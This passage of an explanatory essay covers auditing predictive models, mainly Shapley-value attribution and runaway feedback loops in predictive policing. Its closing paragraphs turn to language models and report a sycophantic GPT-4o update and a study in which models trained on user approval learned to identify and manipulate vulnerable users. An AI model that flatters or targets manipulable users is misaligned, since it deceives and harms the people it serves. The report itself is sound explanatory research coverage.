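Adler and colleagues audited models that used US census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The records list education twice, in words and as a number. The new audit gave both versions a score of 0.65, while the direct audit gave them 0.98 and 0.92, which would suggest that education hardly mattered. Race had only a small influence on all three kinds of model.

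The German credit records, which cover 1,000 people, gave a noisy and apparently arbitrary ranking. Adler and colleagues suspected that the models were too inaccurate to audit this way, since they had little accuracy to lose. The ranking was much steadier when they instead compared each model's new outputs with its original ones, right or wrong. This version would also suit an auditor who rejects the "what you see is what you get" view of the data, because it does not rely on the recorded outcomes.

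Adler and colleagues acknowledged that changing one feature at a time may leave some influence in place. Suppose half of racial group A owns homes in the north and the other half rents in the south, while half of group B rents in the north and the other half owns homes in the south. Neither area nor home ownership alone predicts race, so the audit leaves both unchanged. Together they identify race perfectly, and a model that combines them could discriminate without losing any accuracy in the audit.

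### Shapley values and the problem of the copied feature

Most people who want to know which features matter use a different tool. SHAP, the best-known software, relies on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players. Let v be how far the model's expected output moves from its average when some of an applicant's features are known. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to v, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

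Suppose a model has two features, A and B, where v(A) = 2, v(B) = 4 and v(AB) = 10. If A joins first, it adds 2 and B adds 8. If B joins first, it adds 4 and A adds 6. The average contributions are 4 for A and 6 for B.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, asked what happens when the data contain an exact copy of B. Scheidegger and Friedler were the other two members of the team. Call the copy C. Whichever of B and C joins later adds nothing, and averaging over the six possible orders gives:

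| | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.67 |
| B | 6 | 2.67 |
| C | – | 2.67 |

The model behaves exactly as before, but A now ranks above B. B and its copy, C, now total 5.33, down from 6 for B alone. If B is race and C is a postcode that matches it perfectly, an auditor who lists both will report a smaller role for race than one who lists race alone.

This example uses conditional Shapley values, one of two main versions. To calculate v(A), the software has to fill in B, because the model can't run without it. The conditional version draws B from people with the same value of A. That requires another model of how the features depend on one another for every possible combination, and 20 features have more than a million combinations. The interventional version draws B from everyone, regardless of A. It may therefore run the model on a 20-year-old with 30 years of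 work experience, and the output for such an input reveals little about how the model treats real applicants.

Each version also treats redlining differently. Conditional values can attribute influence to race in a model that doesn't use race as an input, as the 2016 audit does, while interventional values never will. Kumar and colleagues called the choice a "catch-22". A developer can also build a model whose explanations look fair although its decisions are not.

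Their other complaint was that people cannot learn what they want to know from Shapley values. They gave the example of a model that scores people by the formula 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and x has a Shapley value of +2. That person might reasonably conclude that raising x would help, but raising it would lower the score. They also cited a study of data scientists, many of whom misunderstood SHAP's output but relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

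### The defenders' reply and later theorems

SHAP's creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, responded within months in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), written with Chen and Janizek. They argued that interventional and conditional values suit different purposes. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs interventional values, which explain the bank's particular model, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares about the data and needs conditional values.

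Chen and colleagues' loan experiment supports this less than it seems to. They let hypothetical applicants reset their most important features to the average, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster when interventional values were used to choose the features. But in a linear model like theirs, interventional values are by definition the changes in output that such a reset produces, so this result was almost guaranteed. The gene experiment is better evidence. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional values identified more of the 40 than interventional values did.

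The reply is persuasive about the choice between versions, but it doesn't solve the problem of the copied feature. Conditional values gave body mass index some importance in a mortality model that did not use it, and adding the index to the list of features reduced the importance of the others. Chen and colleagues saw this as a possible way to detect hidden bias, but an auditor would still have to justify the list.

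Experts still disagree about when to use interventional or conditional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites some researchers who recommend interventional values for almost every use and others who prefer conditional values for managing risk.

Other limits apply more widely. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves. It recommends defining the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which is closer to what Adler and colleagues did.

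Even exact Shapley values can mislead. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found cases in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones, and in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) they proved that such cases exist for any number of features above two or three. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two yes-or-no features:

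| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the case in the top row, the first feature alone guarantees the output. Yet its Shapley value is 0, and the second feature's is 0.25. Learning the first feature raises the expected output by 0.25 when it is learned first and lowers it by 0.25 when it is learned second, so the two effects cancel. In *The Explanation Game*, the same three researchers, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), proposed keeping Shapley values but defining v differently.

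*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) may matter most to a refused borrower. It proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable when the lender retrains it, and complete. In its example, a lender retrains a model 20 times from different random starting points. SHAP ranks income as the main factor about half the time and the ratio of debt to income the other half. Averaging over many models gives a stable answer only by ranking the two as tied. If a lender gives one of them as the reason for a refusal, that choice may be due to chance in training.

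### Access, audit laws and general-purpose models

All these methods except the 2014 test assume that someone can at least run the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that running the model is not enough for a rigorous audit. They wanted auditors to see the model's internal workings, which would help them search for inputs that make it fail. They also wanted auditors to have access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

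An auditor can learn from queries that postcodes affect the lender's decisions, but not whether the lender tried a model without postcodes and found it just as accurate. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of employment law, people who sue would have to show that an equally effective and less harmful alternative exists, which is hard to do without the defendant's data.

More recent proposals treat access as a matter of degree. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for the most advanced AI companies. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous checking designed to withstand deception.

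Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish the selection rates of different groups and the ratios between them. The law sets no minimum ratio. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found 18 published audits among 391 employers. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it, and an outsider usually can't check. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had looked at 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's own auditors had found at least 17 at the same companies.

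The European Commission has far stronger powers over general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them under the EU's AI Act, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even with access, the Commission still has to decide what to test. Adler and colleagues started with a table of cases, a named feature and a correct answer for each case. A model that drafts contracts, writes software and gives medical advice comes with none of these, so its evaluators have to supply them for each use they examine.

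## Predictive policing that learns from its own patrols

Adler and colleagues audited models against a fixed table of cases, but police records keep growing, and where officers patrol affects which crimes they see and record. If software uses those records to choose the next patrols, the new records from those patrols can appear to confirm an early mistake.

PredPol, which became one of the largest US sellers of predictive policing software, divided cities into small boxes and used only the type, place and time of past crimes to predict which boxes would have the most crime each day. Its formula came from earthquake research. Each area has a background crime rate, and every recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate there, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a critic's objection that seismographs detect earthquakes wherever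 they happen, but what police observe depends on where they go.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey let them estimate drug use without police data. By that estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely poor and non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest.

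The algorithm picked places to patrol for each day of 2011, and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. This disparity reflected bias already in the records. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the new records back in. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest then kept widening. The 20% was an assumption, so the test shows how a loop could work but not how strong it would be in practice.

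One objection is that PredPol did not predict drug crime and used crime reports, not arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data also included incidents without an arrest, and that any records with uneven coverage would cause problems. This is a good answer about copied bias but a less convincing one about the feedback loop, because a resident can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby.

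### Balls in an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, separated these two kinds of record. Discovered incidents are crimes that officers find on patrol, and reported incidents are crimes that residents call in. The five researchers, who included Scheidegger, reduced a city to two areas and one officer, and the police database to an urn. Red balls are incidents recorded in area A, and black balls are incidents recorded in area B. In the simplest version, each day has three steps:

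1. The officer draws a ball at random and patrols the area that matches its colour.
2. The officer puts the ball back.
3. If the patrol discovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

An area with 60% of the balls therefore has a 60% chance of getting the next patrol. Ensign and colleagues wanted each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

If patrols discover crime on 10% of visits to either area, the right split is 50/50, but the urn settles on a split that depends on luck and the starting records. A's final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, A's share will usually end within about 3 points of the 62% it started with, so a long history makes the final split more predictable without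 bringing it closer to 50/50.

Now suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. A should get 48% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets none. B's balls multiply slightly faster, which brings B more patrols and still more balls.

The takeover can take a very long time, however. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B will typically have about 1,260 by the time A has 1,000, so B still gets only 56% of the patrols. A bigger difference in crime speeds up the takeover. So does discarding old records, as PredPol did, because each new ball then makes up more of the urn.

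Reports from residents weaken the loop, since they arrive from both areas every day. Let λ be A's true share of crime. Let κ be the combined rate of reported incidents in the two areas, times the weight given to reports, divided by the difference between their discovery rates (B's minus A's), times the weight given to discoveries. A's long-run share of patrols is then:

(1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

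With crime rates of 10% in A and 30% in B, A should get 25% of the patrols. If the two kinds of incident have equal weight, κ = (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2) = 2, and A gets 17.7%. The error grows as discovered incidents count for more:

| Weight of discovered incidents | Patrols in area A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 17.7% |
| 90% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 0% |

With equal weights, the correct split of 25% of patrols in A doesn't last. B gains more balls both because it has more crime and because it gets more patrols. Only 19% of the new balls are red, so A's share falls until it reaches 17.7%, where the new balls have the same split as the patrols.

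Reports work better as a remedy when the two areas' crime rates are close. If the rates are equal, giving reports any weight brings the split of patrols to 50/50. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in the other area, weighting reports and discoveries equally gives A 46.4% of patrols, slightly below the correct 47.6%. One area therefore gets every patrol only when the system learns solely from its own discoveries.

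### Discarding records to correct the loop

Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often police go to the area. Suppose an officer makes 1,000 patrols, 90% of them in A, and crime is equally common in both areas:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Incidents discovered at a rate of 10% | 90 | 10 |
| Share discarded | 90% | 10% |
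| Incidents kept | 9 | 9 |

The records now balance. If B really had three times as much crime as A, the officer would discover 30 incidents there and keep 27, three times the 9 kept in A. A police force could apply this filter without seeing inside the software, because it changes only the input data.

The filter throws away 82 of the 100 records in the table. Weighting each incident by the inverse of the patrol rate would keep them all, and Ensign and colleagues note that survey statisticians already use this kind of weighting. Neither method can recover information about an area that police never visit. Reported incidents don't need the filter, because patrols do not produce them.

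Ensign and colleagues tested the urn with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents (609) to the area with the second most (379), and then to a randomly chosen area with 7. Using the survey-based estimates of drug use, they calculated that the area with the most incidents should get 56.7% of patrols in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. They ran each urn 1,000 times, for 1,000 simulated days each time, and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory.

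Using only discovered incidents moved the first area's share towards 100% in both comparisons. Adding reports with equal weight reduced the error but did not eliminate it. With the correction, the urns settled around the right shares.

In 300 simulated one-year runs of PredPol itself, patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right values. The correction removed much of the systematic error, but the shares still fluctuated noisily around the right values.

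### Assumptions and field evidence

The model assumes that patrols discover crime and residents report it at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues called this one of their most crucial assumptions and warned that their remedy might fail without it.

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey in which the share of victims who reported crimes to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. An algorithm similar to PredPol's then chose 50 hot spots a day using only the reported crimes.

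Usaquén, the district with the lowest reporting rate, got 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported crimes, got 126.1%. Patrols added nothing to the data, so the error arose without a feedback loop. If two areas had equal crime but Bogotá's highest and lowest reporting rates (33% and 13%), a system that allocated patrols by reported crime would send 72% of them (33 ÷ 46) to the area with the higher rate, and Ensign and colleagues' correction would not fix this.

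Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate. The adjusted predictions came closer to the true number of hot spots per district but often put them in the wrong places within a district. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing areas with similar crime records to find places where reporting looks unusual. Its method can flag records for investigation but cannot estimate how much crime is missing from them.

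The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols scare off burglars, a heavily patrolled area may produce fewer crime reports, which would lead the software to send fewer patrols there. Akpinar and colleagues cite an experiment in Pittsburgh in which police made 20,000 hot-spot patrols and only 4 arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. Patrols that make so few arrests add little data that could drive a runaway feedback loop. But the effect on crime varies, and a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant drop.

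The best-known field test took place in Los Angeles between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in three police divisions were randomly given either an algorithm's map of 20 target boxes or a police analyst's. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the proportions of arrested people who were Black, Latino or white. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the boxes also had more reported crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software.

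This is fair evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. It doesn't show that either was unbiased, and it is a poor test for a feedback loop. Days using the algorithm and days using the analysts' maps alternated at random in the same neighbourhoods, so any effect that built up in the records would have influenced both. The trial also targeted burglary and car crime, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues wrote that pessimism might be warranted if a system used arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

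Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) also found mixed results when they simulated policing in Baltimore. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* compared PredPol over 300 days with two versions of ordinary hot-spot mapping. PredPol was the most accurate in 87.5% of scenarios and usually the fairest between races, but in every scenario its patrols became less evenly matched to crime across neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods it over-policed were mostly white when it used all crime records and mostly Black when it used only records of aggravated assault. Feedback loops can magnify an imbalance in any direction, and they also occur with hot-spot mapping.

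Evidence from real deployments suggests that officers sometimes ignored the software. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 agencies and found that they disproportionately targeted poor, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined one customer, Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 0.5% of 23,631 predictions matched a reported crime of the right type. Officers had visited only 129 of the predicted locations, and officials said those visits were coincidental.

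Predictions can cause a runaway loop only if police follow them, so an outsider checking for one needs to know where patrols went as well as what the software recommended. Of the 38 agencies, only Plainfield gave the journalists more than one day of patrol data.

Matching patrols to crime would be a value choice even with perfect data. Ensign and colleagues justify this goal by imagining a city with exactly enough officers to stop every crime. A real city might prioritize assaults over drug possession, or want to limit the harm that frequent stops do to residents. The correction would then have to aim at a different target.

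### What became of PredPol

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, but told The Markup that it had not bought the company's crime-prediction code. SoundThinking already owned HunchLab, another predictive system. SoundThinking (2025) announced that its patrol product, ResourceRouter, had more than doubled its number of customers in 2024. The company attributed this growth to new tools for managing patrols, so the figure does not measure how many departments rely on predictions.

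Some US cities have banned predictive policing. Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, did so in 2020, and Oakland followed within a year. Federal agencies are moving in the other direction. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a Border Patrol programme that searches licence-plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags cars for police to stop. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity. If the results of these stops help train the next round of flags, the agency will learn far more about flagged drivers than about everyone else.

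In August 2025 the British government announced plans for a map that would predict where crime is likely to happen in England and Wales, due by 2030. Walker-Smith (2026) reported in *PoliceAI* that a national centre to develop and spread police AI launched in June 2026. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a knife-crime model already in use at West Midlands Police, and warns of feedback loops and uneven reporting. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the campaign group Liberty calls for compulsory independent testing and a regulator that can enforce it.

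Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban generally does not cover software that ranks places, so a European police force could still buy a product like PredPol, even though this is the kind of product the urn model describes.

### Other systems that shape their own data

Ensign and colleagues expected similar problems in hiring, lending and college admissions, where decision-makers see results only for the people they accept. Gebru's *Race and Gender* (2019) describes a hiring model that learns from a company's successful employees. If the workplace is hostile to women, fewer of them succeed, the model recommends fewer women, and the next set of records seems to confirm its recommendations.

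Lending fits the urn model only partly. The urn counts incidents without dividing by patrols, whereas a lender that compares repayment rates doesn't make a group look safer just by lending to more of its members. But if the lender stops lending to a group altogether, it will get no repayments that could prove it wrong.

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt developed a general theory of models whose use changes their data in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, and optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use produces. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data change only mildly in response to the model and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved.

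A stable prediction can still be inaccurate. The 17.7% split in the urn model is stable in a similar sense, because new records keep confirming it. But the theory also covers predictions that change the world itself, such as a traffic forecast that may send drivers onto another road. In the urn model, the amount of crime stays the same and only the records change.

Language models can shape future training data by filling the web with text. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that when each generation of models learns from the last one's output, rare material disappears first. If a phrase makes up 1% of the original text, a sample of 100 phrases has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample can't bring it back.

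This resembles the urn with equal crime rates, where chance alone produces a lasting imbalance. But the urn keeps its old balls, while these experiments largely replaced the old text with new. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that adding generated text to the original data, instead of replacing it, prevents the collapse. The human text then limits the feedback, as residents' reports do in the urn.

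Training on users' approval creates another loop, because the model's answers influence the ratings it learns from. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others normally.

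Ensign and colleagues' correction would not solve this. It works because a crime discovered in a heavily patrolled area is still a crime, so the police only need to adjust for how often they looked. But a user's approval may itself be mistaken, since people can like an answer that is false or bad for them. A developer could therefore weight every user's rating correctly and still train the model to flatter.
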